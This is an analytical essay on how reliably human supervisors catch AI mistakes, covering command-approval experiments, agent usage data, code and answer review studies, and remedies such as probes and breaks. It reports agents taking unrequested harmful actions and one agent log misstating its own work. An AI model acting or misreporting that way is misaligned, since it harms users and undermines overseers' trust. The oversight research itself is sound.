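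Deferring to the AI also makes more sense as it gets more accurate. Suppose a radiologist decides correctly whether to recall a woman 80% of the time, and that the radiologist and the AI make mistakes independently. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Writing e for the AI's error rate and r for the radiologist's,

chance that the AI is the one that's wrong = e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r]

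This example assumes a radiologist who is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, as in Dratsch's experiment, the chance that it is wrong when the two disagree is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, so the radiologist should usually stick to their own decision. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.198), or about 4%. A radiologist who always defers to this second AI will be right more often than one who never does, but will catch none of its errors.

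In practice, radiologists are more certain of some decisions than others, and can overrule the AI when the evidence is very clear. Missing a cancer is also worse than recalling a healthy woman, which is a reason to recall a woman when only the radiologist sees something suspicious, even if the AI is usually right in such cases.

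## How often do people catch an AI agent's mistakes?

A radiologist who follows a wrong AI rating still makes the final decision, but an AI agent takes actions itself. Its supervisor has to approve each action, watch the actions as they happen, or check the finished work. Researchers have studied approving and checking far more often than watching, and mostly with coding agents.

### Approving dangerous commands

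The largest test of approval is Anthropic's experiment from August 2026. A research vendor showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where approving the command did not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

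Lack of evidence on the screen probably wasn't the main problem. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including nearly all the ones people refused, though it may have had more context than the testers.

The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who saw it early and those who saw it late were different people. If the vendor chose the command's position at random, the two groups should have been alike, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did this. Testers who clicked "approve" without reading would have got through more prompts. If that made them more likely to see the command late, the detection rate would appear to fall even if nobody became less careful.

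The size of the late group is also missing, but the other figures put a limit on it. If everyone who met the command at an intermediate point refused it between 5% and 17% of the time, the late group was largest when there was nobody in between:

late share × 5% + (1 − late share) × 17% = 13.6%

This gives a late share of about 28%, or roughly 300 testers, so the 5% figure is based on at most about 15 refusals.

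The drop of 12 percentage points, taken at face value, is close to the average of 10 that Teichner found in vigilance experiments. But the testers started from a much lower detection rate, so their rate fell by about 70%. A stricter criterion, meaning less willingness to refuse commands, could explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. It would have to shift by 0.7 standard deviations, with no loss of sensitivity (d'). The same shift would cut false alarms from, say, 3% to 0.5%, so the missing counts of harmless commands that testers refused early and late would help test this explanation.

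The testers also had little to lose. Someone working in a disposable environment might approve a command that they would reject if it could affect their own files.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures when it announced that the automated checker would replace manual approval as the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss most dangerous commands, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers catch in their own projects.

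### What users do in ordinary work

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively, but the rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were fine.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which fits the idea that attention lapses when prompts are frequent and nearly always harmless. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they want something different rather than because they found an error.

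The 97% excludes commands that users never see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each session, and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. But users chose the mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs. The figures also leave out harmful actions that users refused, so they don't show what share of harmful actions users caught.

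Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. It divides sessions into turns, which start when the agent begins working and end when it stops. A typical turn takes about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% took more than 45 minutes.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
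| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users may have learned when to check the agent's work.

A less flattering explanation is automation complacency. After hundreds of sessions without a disaster, people may stop checking individual actions and interrupt only for obvious problems. The news site The Decoder played down the rise in interruptions, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

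Interruptions could become more common even if people paid no more attention. A user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user who has turned approval off has to interrupt. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt. People who keep using the product for 750 sessions may already have differed from the average new user when they started.

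The reasons for interrupting don't show how often users catch mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which users can notice without reading its commands. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions are the same for all users, new users interrupt to correct or inform the agent in 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 3%. An AI model classified the reasons, and nobody counted the errors that users missed.

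Within the company, however, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because there was less to correct, because they were paying less attention, or both.

Both readings of the usage data could be partly right. An experienced developer may quickly see that an agent has misunderstood the job but still miss one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones.

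### A game with many more threats

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or block an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. On average, players missed about a third of the threats, but only 12% of the most obviously destructive ones.

The data cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, so a typical play lasted about ten commands, which is too short to learn much about fatigue from. Misses increased towards the end of plays, but players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

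Players did better than Anthropic's testers partly because they blocked more commands. They blocked some of the safe commands about half the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. 7% of players approved every command.

The difference in prevalence alone could explain why players caught about 66% of threats and the testers only 13.6%. Suppose players had a d' of 2, and that only one command in 50 was dangerous instead of about one in three. The best cut-off would then rise by

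(ln(49) − ln(66/34)) / 2 = 1.6 standard deviations

and the detection rate would fall from 66% to about 12%. This assumes that misses and false alarms matter as much in one setting as in the other. Such a close match is partly luck, since nobody measured d' in either study and the testers couldn't know how rare the dangerous commands were. Still, rarity could produce a gap this large without any help from fatigue or trust.

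The game is weak evidence about real work. Its players were volunteers who knew they were looking for threats and lost points for mistakes. The commands also differed from those in the experiment.

### Checking finished code

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the 36 programmers resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though people who review an agent's finished work can take their time and the evidence stays in front of them. Rarity can't explain the low rate, because most tasks began with faulty code.

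All participants had to get the agent's code to pass a set of automatic checks, and in 65 of the 71 cases they also evaluated it in some other way. The table shows how successful they were.

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
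| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages. Counting those two, they noticed at least 32 defects, or about 45%, slightly higher than the share they fixed.

People most often missed the defect because their checks couldn't have revealed it. In 23 cases, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible, but it would check a different part of the code. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total wouldn't be zero.

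Five times, people produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant. Paying closer attention might have helped some of them, but others may not have understood the code well enough to know what the right output was.

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had missed the defect, they still gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. The professional programmers in Basili and Selby's study were similarly overconfident.

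The time people spent was a better predictor of whether they resolved the defect. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved it and 5.8 when they didn't. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so these averages don't show how much extra checking would have helped.

People also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher on the five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect.

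### After a visible failure

Some of the agent's code failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed out the problem. Overall, people resolved about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round, although Dissanayake and colleagues had expected such a failure to make them more suspicious on later tasks.

The timing seemed to matter, though. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came immediately after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful and that one success is enough to undo this.

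That explanation fits the 50% better than the 9%. If the extra care had simply worn off, people should have returned to the roughly 40% they managed before any failure, but they dropped far below it. A correct result after a failure might make people more trusting than they were at first, perhaps because the agent seems to have recovered. But the group that resolved 1 of 11 had only six people and faced a different mix of tasks. The gap remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but with so few people it could easily shrink or disappear in a larger study.

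### Checking an agent's answers

An agent that searches the web may return only an answer and a record of what it did, without the tests that come with code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such answers from Microsoft's agent Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

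In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In a simpler task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log.

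Some people noticed a warning sign and ignored it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, people judged answers that the agent had already produced. Two out of three were wrong. The researchers summarized the agent's work in three ways and also made the full record available.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
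|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary had only about 23 judgments of wrong answers, and the tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking may reflect which errors were easier to find.

When people accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Several said its steps were logical or that they would have done much the same. The detection rate was lowest with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on process. An agent can make a sensible plan, visit the right website and still overlook one condition of the task, and a summary of the plan will look just as good as if the agent had done everything properly.

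If a sensible-looking plan is equally common with right and wrong answers, its likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing one should not change a person's belief about the answer. A plan that looks wrong can still be informative, and people did find some errors by spotting steps they would have done differently.

The third study gave 12 new participants eight answers each, half of them wrong. They could use the web freely, so some redid much of the task themselves. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with Magentic-UI's ordinary display and 13 of 24 with a new one that highlighted requirements and assumptions. The new display mainly changed how confident they were. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the new one.

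Their mistakes resembled those of the programmers. People often did real checks, but only on the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

### What developers say they do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The interviews help explain why people check so selectively, but they can't show how often people catch mistakes.

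Developers spent most of their effort before and after the agent worked. They wrote instructions, agreed on a plan and split large jobs into small pieces, then reviewed the result. One said he read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because his colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

Much of the reviewing was less thorough. Developers relied on plans and test results, as Mitchell and colleagues had also noted, and skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd. Some of this was efficient, because an agent asked to fix one problem might also change other parts of the code, so careful reviewers had to start again after every correction.

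Developers also trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought it looked legitimate, but he may not have known enough to recognize an error. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake, just as two human readers can.

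The interviews took place more than a year ago, when these developers mostly gave agents small, quick tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that longer and more complex tasks may need different habits.

### Watching an agent while it works

When people approve commands or check finished work, the work waits for them, although an agent may already have done damage while writing the code they review. In on-the-loop supervision, a person watches the agent live and can miss an error by looking away. But they don't have to click through hundreds of prompts, so they can save their attention for risky moments. Because of these differences, we can't infer from the detection rates above how many errors a live watcher would catch.

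Many people don't seem to watch agents as they work. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning. They relied on cues such as an unusually long run. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

Participants in the first Magentic-UI study also wanted to leave the agent running and do something else. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the ticket price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time.

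The closest thing to a direct test is *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing eight others. Each website contained a dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into doing something they may not want, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. While watching, people could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement. They didn't know the study was about manipulation.

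People avoided most of the dark patterns more often when watching the agent than when working alone. But Operator may account for much of this improvement. In the researchers' earlier test of Operator by itself, it avoided the dark pattern on 11 of the 16 tasks. On each of those 11, more than 90% of the people watching it also avoided the pattern. On the other five, Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation, so the result depended more on the person.

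| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected option | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Across these five tasks, people watching the agent avoided the dark pattern about 54% of the time on average. Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people. The researchers also found that people's attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and that they were less aware of the manipulation than when they did the task themselves. So a person can get a better result with an agent while understanding less about what happened.

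This was still easier than supervising an agent live, because every task contained a dark pattern, the recordings were short, and people could pause them. The experiment couldn't test how well people monitor an agent after hours without a problem, or whether they would have stopped a real one in time.

People can disagree even about how many errors a run contains. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), annotators with identical instructions marked where a person should have stepped in during one recorded run by a coding agent. They flagged between 6 and 15 of its 56 actions. The annotator who flagged 6 caught at most 40% of the points that needed intervention if the one who flagged 15 was right. If the one who flagged 6 was right, the other raised at least 9 false alarms.

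One way around this is to judge interventions by their results. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a supervisor sees each irreversible action just before a simulated office agent takes it. The supervisor can let the action go ahead or, once per run, replace it with a different one. It loses credit if it lets the agent make a mistake or interferes with a run that would have succeeded, so it can't score well by always intervening. The supervisors in this test are AI models. A version with people would also need long runs and rare errors, so that people had time to become less attentive and more trusting.

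## What raises the detection rate?

A remedy helps only if it addresses the cause of the misses. A break may help a developer whose attention has drifted, but it doesn't address misses that happen because errors are rare.

Remedies also differ in how many false alarms they add. Suppose the developer from the first section becomes readier to object, loosening their criterion by half a standard deviation. In 1,000 steps, they would catch 7.7 of the 10 harmful steps instead of 6, but also stop about 60 correct steps instead of 20. Each extra catch would come with more than 20 extra false alarms. Better sensitivity (d') would raise detection without adding false alarms, but it is harder to achieve.

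### Breaks and feedback

Breaks can reduce the vigilance decrement. In N. H. Mackworth's experiments, both a half-hour rest and a telephone call helped. Later experiments suggest that even a short change of task can help. In 2011 Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras found that detection held steady when people occasionally stopped to recall digits they had memorised. William Helton and Paul Russell compared several kinds of interruption in 2015 and found that complete rest worked best.

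Breaks can only recover what people lose during a watch. Suppose someone catches 80% of errors in the first half-hour and 70% after that, a 10-point drop that is about the average in Teichner's analysis. Over two hours they catch 72.5%. If two people alternate every half-hour, the rate rises to 80%. False alarms would probably rise too, because much of the decline comes from people needing more evidence before they report an error.

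Breaks may help people who approve an agent's commands even less. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and 13.6% overall, so breaks that kept them at the early rate would have raised the overall rate by only three or four percentage points.

N. H. Mackworth also found that detection declined less when he told people whether they had caught each signal. But people also learn from accurate feedback how rare errors are. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every answer made people even more reluctant to report rare targets. Feedback can therefore reduce one cause of misses and worsen another. It is also hard to provide in ordinary work, where nobody knows which errors the monitor missed.

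### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs, forcing slower answers and adding other targets that appeared often. According to Peltier and Becker, only one of the seven raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, may help people catch rare ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment in which people searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. The search was interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags, in which half the bags contained a target and people got feedback. People missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. Their ability to tell bags with targets from bags without stayed about the same, so the bursts seem to have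 kept them as willing to report a target as they would be if targets were common.

This remedy adds a lot of work. The bursts added 400 bags to the 1,000 people already had to search, and 200 artificial targets to the 20 rare ones. The effect also wears off within a few dozen items, so one burst at the start of a shift wouldn't be enough.

Chen and Howe judge one of the other six attempts, adding a frequent target, more favorably than Peltier and Becker do. They report that people found more of a rare tool when another tool appeared often. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the bags didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Frequent targets may help only when they belong to the same category as the rare one.

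Two later studies tested bursts on people trained for this kind of work, one on specialists who read cervical smears and the other on new airport screeners. In both, the bursts loosened people's criterion, making them readier to say yes, and also improved their sensitivity. Bursts may therefore help people distinguish targets from non-targets, at least in some tasks.

### Probes scattered through the work

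Artificial targets can also be spread through the job, rather than given in bursts, as probes, which are known errors inserted to measure or maintain the monitor's attention. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real displays, only 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with feedback raised detection in the real ones, and it made no reliable difference whether the extra displays came in a single block or one at a time.

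The later experiments had two targets, T and O, each in 10% of the real displays. In two of these experiments, one letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The table shows the share of real targets that people found in those two experiments.

| | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both letters, 32 people | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Both letters, 81 people | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Letter in 80% of probes, same 81 people | 70.5% | 78.9% |
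| Letter in 20% of probes, same 81 people | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The last of these gains could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, probes didn't improve detection of a letter that never appeared in them. This may be because probes affected where people looked first. Eye tracking showed that people with probes started with shapes that resembled the most common probe letter, such as Ls when that letter was T, but didn't examine more of the display before giving up than they did without probes.

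False alarms didn't rise measurably, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that sensitivity improved, though they admit that false alarms were too rare to calculate d'. A looser criterion could produce the gain from 68.7% to 74.4% while raising false alarms only from, say, 1.0% to 1.5%, and a rise that small would be hard to notice. The eye movements are better evidence that people were searching differently.

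Becker and colleagues also recommend telling people about the probes they miss, but it's unclear from their experiment whether this helps. People who got feedback found 75.1% of targets, compared with 68.0% for those who didn't, but these averages include the half of the experiment without probes, when nobody got feedback. The gain from probes didn't differ reliably between the two groups, so the people who got feedback may just have been better at the task.

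These experiments used one probe for every three real displays. If an employer used the same ratio in a job where 1% of items contain an error, and detection rose by six percentage points, monitors would catch six more errors in 10,000 items. They would have to check about 3,300 probes to do so, or more than 500 for each additional error caught. The gain might be larger when errors are that rare, because people miss more of them to begin with, and fewer probes might be enough. These experiments tested neither possibility.

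### Fake weapons and fake tumours

Airports already use probes, through a system called threat image projection. It puts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly score is too low have to retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research that found airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data on the system are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference the system caused.

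The fakes have to look real. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns that unrealistic fakes give people one more kind of thing to search for, which makes the search harder. It also says that inserting fakes in short bursts works as well as scattering them at random.

Chen and Howe used a simulation to test whether probes, extra images that always contain a target, could replace the second reader in breast screening. Students searched noisy images for a target that appeared in 4% of them. In the usual arrangement, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. In the new one, one person examined each image, which left time for probes. About four in ten of the images that person saw were probes, which raised the share containing a target to 44%. Two reviewers then checked that person's reports.

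When the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumours, detection seemed to rise, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%. Sensitivity was no better than with two readers. An easier version with letters gave weak evidence of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

The probes may still have helped. They matched the sensitivity of a pair of readers for the same amount of work, and a second reader usually catches some extra errors. Only about 14 people did the first reading in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a moderate advantage for either arrangement. Still, a screening programme would probably reject anything that sent one healthy woman in five for more tests.

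The students knew about the probes because Chen and Howe thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists. Deception may not be necessary, since a monitor can know that some items are probes without being able to tell which ones. None of the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues reported anything odd about the mammograms added to their workload.

### Known answers in data labelling

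Companies that train AI models often pay many people to label images or text, and mix in items with known answers, which also serve as probes, to train and score the labelers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested how common errors should be among these items, using a platform where people label medical images for rewards.

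In one experiment, people looked for blasts, a type of cancerous cell, in pictures of white blood cells. Blasts always made up 20% of the unlabelled pictures. In the pictures that came with feedback, they made up 20% for some people and 50% for others. The people in the 50% group missed fewer blasts in the unlabelled pictures. Their misses and false alarms were also more evenly balanced, as would happen if they had become more willing to call a cell a blast.

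When errors are rare, it may be best to give feedback on a balanced set, because feedback on ordinary work teaches people that there is almost never an error. But a prevalence of 20% is high compared with the error rate of a dependable agent.

Epping and colleagues also asked some people for the probability that a cell was a blast instead of a yes or no. This reduced misses further, partly because the platform could correct the answers afterwards. If people's estimates are consistently too low, the correction adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

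corrected log odds = a × stated log odds + b

The known answers show which values of a and b fit best. With a = 1 and b = ln(4), for example, a stated probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) becomes 50% (odds of 1 to 1). The correction can compensate for a criterion that is too strict, because the stated probability still reflects the person's doubt, but it can't recover an error that the person never noticed.

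Adding more people and taking a majority vote can backfire. In an earlier laboratory study with the same cells, individuals missed 51.1% of blasts when blasts made up 10% of the pictures. If each person has a 48.9% chance of catching a blast, independently of the others, a majority of three catches it with probability

0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 48.4%

which is slightly worse than one person alone, and larger crowds do worse still. If one vote out of three were enough to flag a picture, the same people would catch about 87%, at the price of more false alarms. In practice they would catch fewer, because people tend to miss the same things.

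### Rewards, pledges and false feedback

If low prevalence makes people too strict, a larger reward for finding rare errors should loosen their criterion. In 2009 Navalpakkam and colleagues found that rewards could restore detection of rare targets, but two later teams got conflicting results. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* supports a partial effect. People looked for three kinds of target under time pressure, and they missed fewer of the rare ones when those earned more points than when all three earned the same. The points bought entries in a £25 lottery, so the experiments didn't test the effect of a substantial bonus.

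Probes would make it much cheaper to pay people to check. In the earlier pay example, an employee who lost the payment for any missed error needed $100 per item to make checking worthwhile when 0.1% of items were wrong. If the employer also makes 2% of items probes and withholds payment for missed ones, an employee who doesn't check will miss an error or a probe on about 2.1% of items. The necessary payment falls to 10 cents / 0.021, or less than $5 per item. This works only if employees can't recognise the probes.

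Other ways of motivating people cost less, but the results are mixed. Kunar and colleagues falsely told one group of students that they were missing too many cancers. Those students then missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Telling another group that they were doing better than average had no effect. When the researchers falsely told people that they had too many misses and too many false alarms, misses didn't fall reliably and false alarms went up.

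Negative feedback also seems to discourage people. Students who received it missed the fewest cancers but rated their own effort lowest, at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for those without feedback and 4.5 for those who received positive feedback. How hard monitors say they tried is therefore a poor guide to how many errors they caught.

If an employer lied like this, monitors who compared notes would soon find that they had all been told they were worse than average, and they might then ignore honest feedback too. Probes let the employer tell monitors their true scores.

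Kunar and colleagues also tried honest encouragement. Signing a pledge to do their best improved people's sensitivity when looking for a rare letter, but didn't help them find cancers in mammograms. Reading a passage about how screening saves lives reduced missed cancers by loosening people's criterion for reporting one, without a reliable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, and none were radiologists, who already know why screening matters.

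### Changing what people see or do

Better presentation should help most when the evidence is hard to see. *Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that little except more time and attention can prevent these misses. People are more likely to miss the same target repeatedly when it is hard to see, and drawing attention to such targets reduced the misses somewhat. When an agent is about to delete a folder, showing the folder's contents might therefore help more than printing the folder's name in red.

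Microsoft's researchers tested a display for their web agent that highlighted requirements and assumptions. People using it found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but they didn't catch more of them and were more confident when they missed one. Each display tested had only 24 wrong answers to catch, so the true difference in detection rates could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction.

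Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a dilemma that a better layout won't easily solve. A full record of an agent's steps is too long to read, but a summary can hide the step that went wrong. People also felt lost when a display left out the process entirely. Even a complete record may not show which sources the agent failed to consult.

Changing the question people are asked can have a larger effect, as it did when Braz and colleagues asked code reviewers to look for security problems. Becker and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. The effect returned in a later experiment when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target.

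If screeners had to pick something on every display, every display without a target would produce a false alarm, which would be too many for an airport to handle. The method might suit other jobs better, such as a developer picking the most worrying of an agent's last 50 actions and investigating it properly. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would still fail if the harmful action looked routine.

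When people press the wrong key out of habit, the obvious remedy is to let them undo it, as Fleck and Mitroff did in their experiment. An agent could wait a few seconds before running an approved command, but this would help only users who realise their mistake in time.

### Handing the job back for a while

Automation researchers have tried to reduce complacency by having the machine periodically return a task to the person. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this with a flight simulation like the one described earlier. During the first 40 minutes, people were poor at catching the faults that the computer missed. Some then had to watch the gauges without the computer's help for ten minutes. After the computer took over again, they caught significantly more of the faults it missed than they had before.

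Handing the task back only to people who had been doing badly worked about as well as handing it back to everyone. This is useful because manual work gives up some of the benefit of automation, so an employer would want to use as little of it as possible.

The improvement may have had causes other than lower trust in the computer. During the ten minutes, people had to find every fault themselves, so they also saw more faults than usual, as they would in a burst of frequent targets. The change may also have relieved their boredom. Separating these explanations would require comparing manual control with an equal number of probes and with a plain break.

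Manual work may also help people keep the skills Bainbridge worried they would lose. A developer who writes some code without an agent may stay better at recognising faulty code, but that is a guess based on studies of cockpits and factories.

### What people have tried with AI agents

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on people who supervise AI agents. The Microsoft display is the clearest example of one they have tested. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved more silent defects after seeing the results of their first three tasks, but practice may explain the improvement. Anthropic has mostly turned to an automated checker instead of trying to make people better at approving commands.

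The evidence for breaks, bursts, rewards, pledges and periodic manual control all comes from other kinds of work. Probes are a partial exception, because Anthropic's vendor slipped a dangerous command into each session, though only to measure detection. Each tester saw just one, so the experiment couldn't show whether regular probes would keep people alert.

Adding probes to permission prompts would be fairly easy, as long as the software never ran a fake command that the user approved. Measuring one person's detection rate would be slow, though. Someone who saw 100 prompts a day, one of them a probe, would need 50 working days to see 50 probes. If they caught half, the margin of error would still be about 14 percentage points either way.

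Choosing the probes would be harder, because practice at spotting one kind of error may not help people spot another. The students who practised on Ts got no better at finding Os. Destructive commands are easy to fake, and users might well get better at spotting them, but a developer who has learned to catch suspicious deletions may still accept a billing program that ignores refunds.

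## How much error gets past a person who supervises agents?

Raising the detection rate by ten percentage points matters a lot if an agent makes a hundred harmful mistakes a day, and hardly at all if it makes one a year. The number of errors that get through is

escaped errors = actions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week and 10 of them are harmful, an error rate of 0.1%. The table applies four of the detection rates from earlier sections.

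| Detection rate | Who achieved it | Harmful actions that get through (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 9.5 |
| 13.6% | All of the testers | 8.6 |
| 39% | Programmers dealing with silent defects in an agent's code | 6.1 |
| 85% | Inspectors of nuclear weapons parts | 1.5 |

These are averages, and individual weeks will vary. A supervisor who catches 13.6% of harmful actions will catch none in about one week in four (0.864¹⁰ = 23%). One who catches 85% will still miss at least one in about four weeks out of five (1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%), which matters if a single deleted database could ruin the company.

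The company can't pick one of these rates for its own supervisors, because each depends on the kinds of error, how common they were and how readily people objected. The weapons inspectors, for example, also rejected 35% of the good parts. A supervisor with the same false-alarm rate would stop about 3,500 harmless actions a week.

The formula also counts every harmful action equally. Players of the browser game missed the most obviously destructive commands less often than they missed threats in general. If real supervisors are similar, the damage that gets past them may be smaller than the number of errors suggests.

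### When the agent improves

Suppose the agents become ten times more reliable, so that only one action in 10,000 is harmful. A tenth as many errors will get through if supervisors catch the same share as before, but more than a tenth will if they catch a smaller share.

| Detection rate before and after | Escaped errors before | Escaped errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39%, then 39% | 6.1 | 0.61 | 10 times |
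| 39%, then 13.6% | 6.1 | 0.86 | 7 times |
| 85%, then 39% | 1.5 | 0.61 | 2.5 times |
| 85%, then 5% | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.6 times |

When agents improve, a supervisor's loss of vigilance does the most harm if that supervisor had been catching most of the errors. If the supervisor was catching few, the company keeps nearly all of the gain even if they stop looking. When agents make a tenth as many errors, more can escape than before only if the supervisor had been catching over 90% of them. For example, if errors fall from 10 to 1 but detection falls from 95% to zero, escaped errors rise from 0.5 to 1.

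Rarity alone would lower detection somewhat. The monitor with a d' of 3 from the section on rare errors, who minimizes misses and false alarms combined, would catch about 21% of errors at a rate of one in 1,000 and 6% at one in 10,000. Escaped errors would still fall from 7.9 to 0.94 per 10,000 items, a factor of about eight. Trust in the agent might lower detection further, but the experiments on trust used much less reliable machines.

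People also tend to give a better agent more to do. If each action were a tenth as likely to be an error, but the company's agents took ten times as many actions and detection fell from 39% to 13.6%, escaped errors would rise from 6.1 a week to 8.6.

### Adding a classifier

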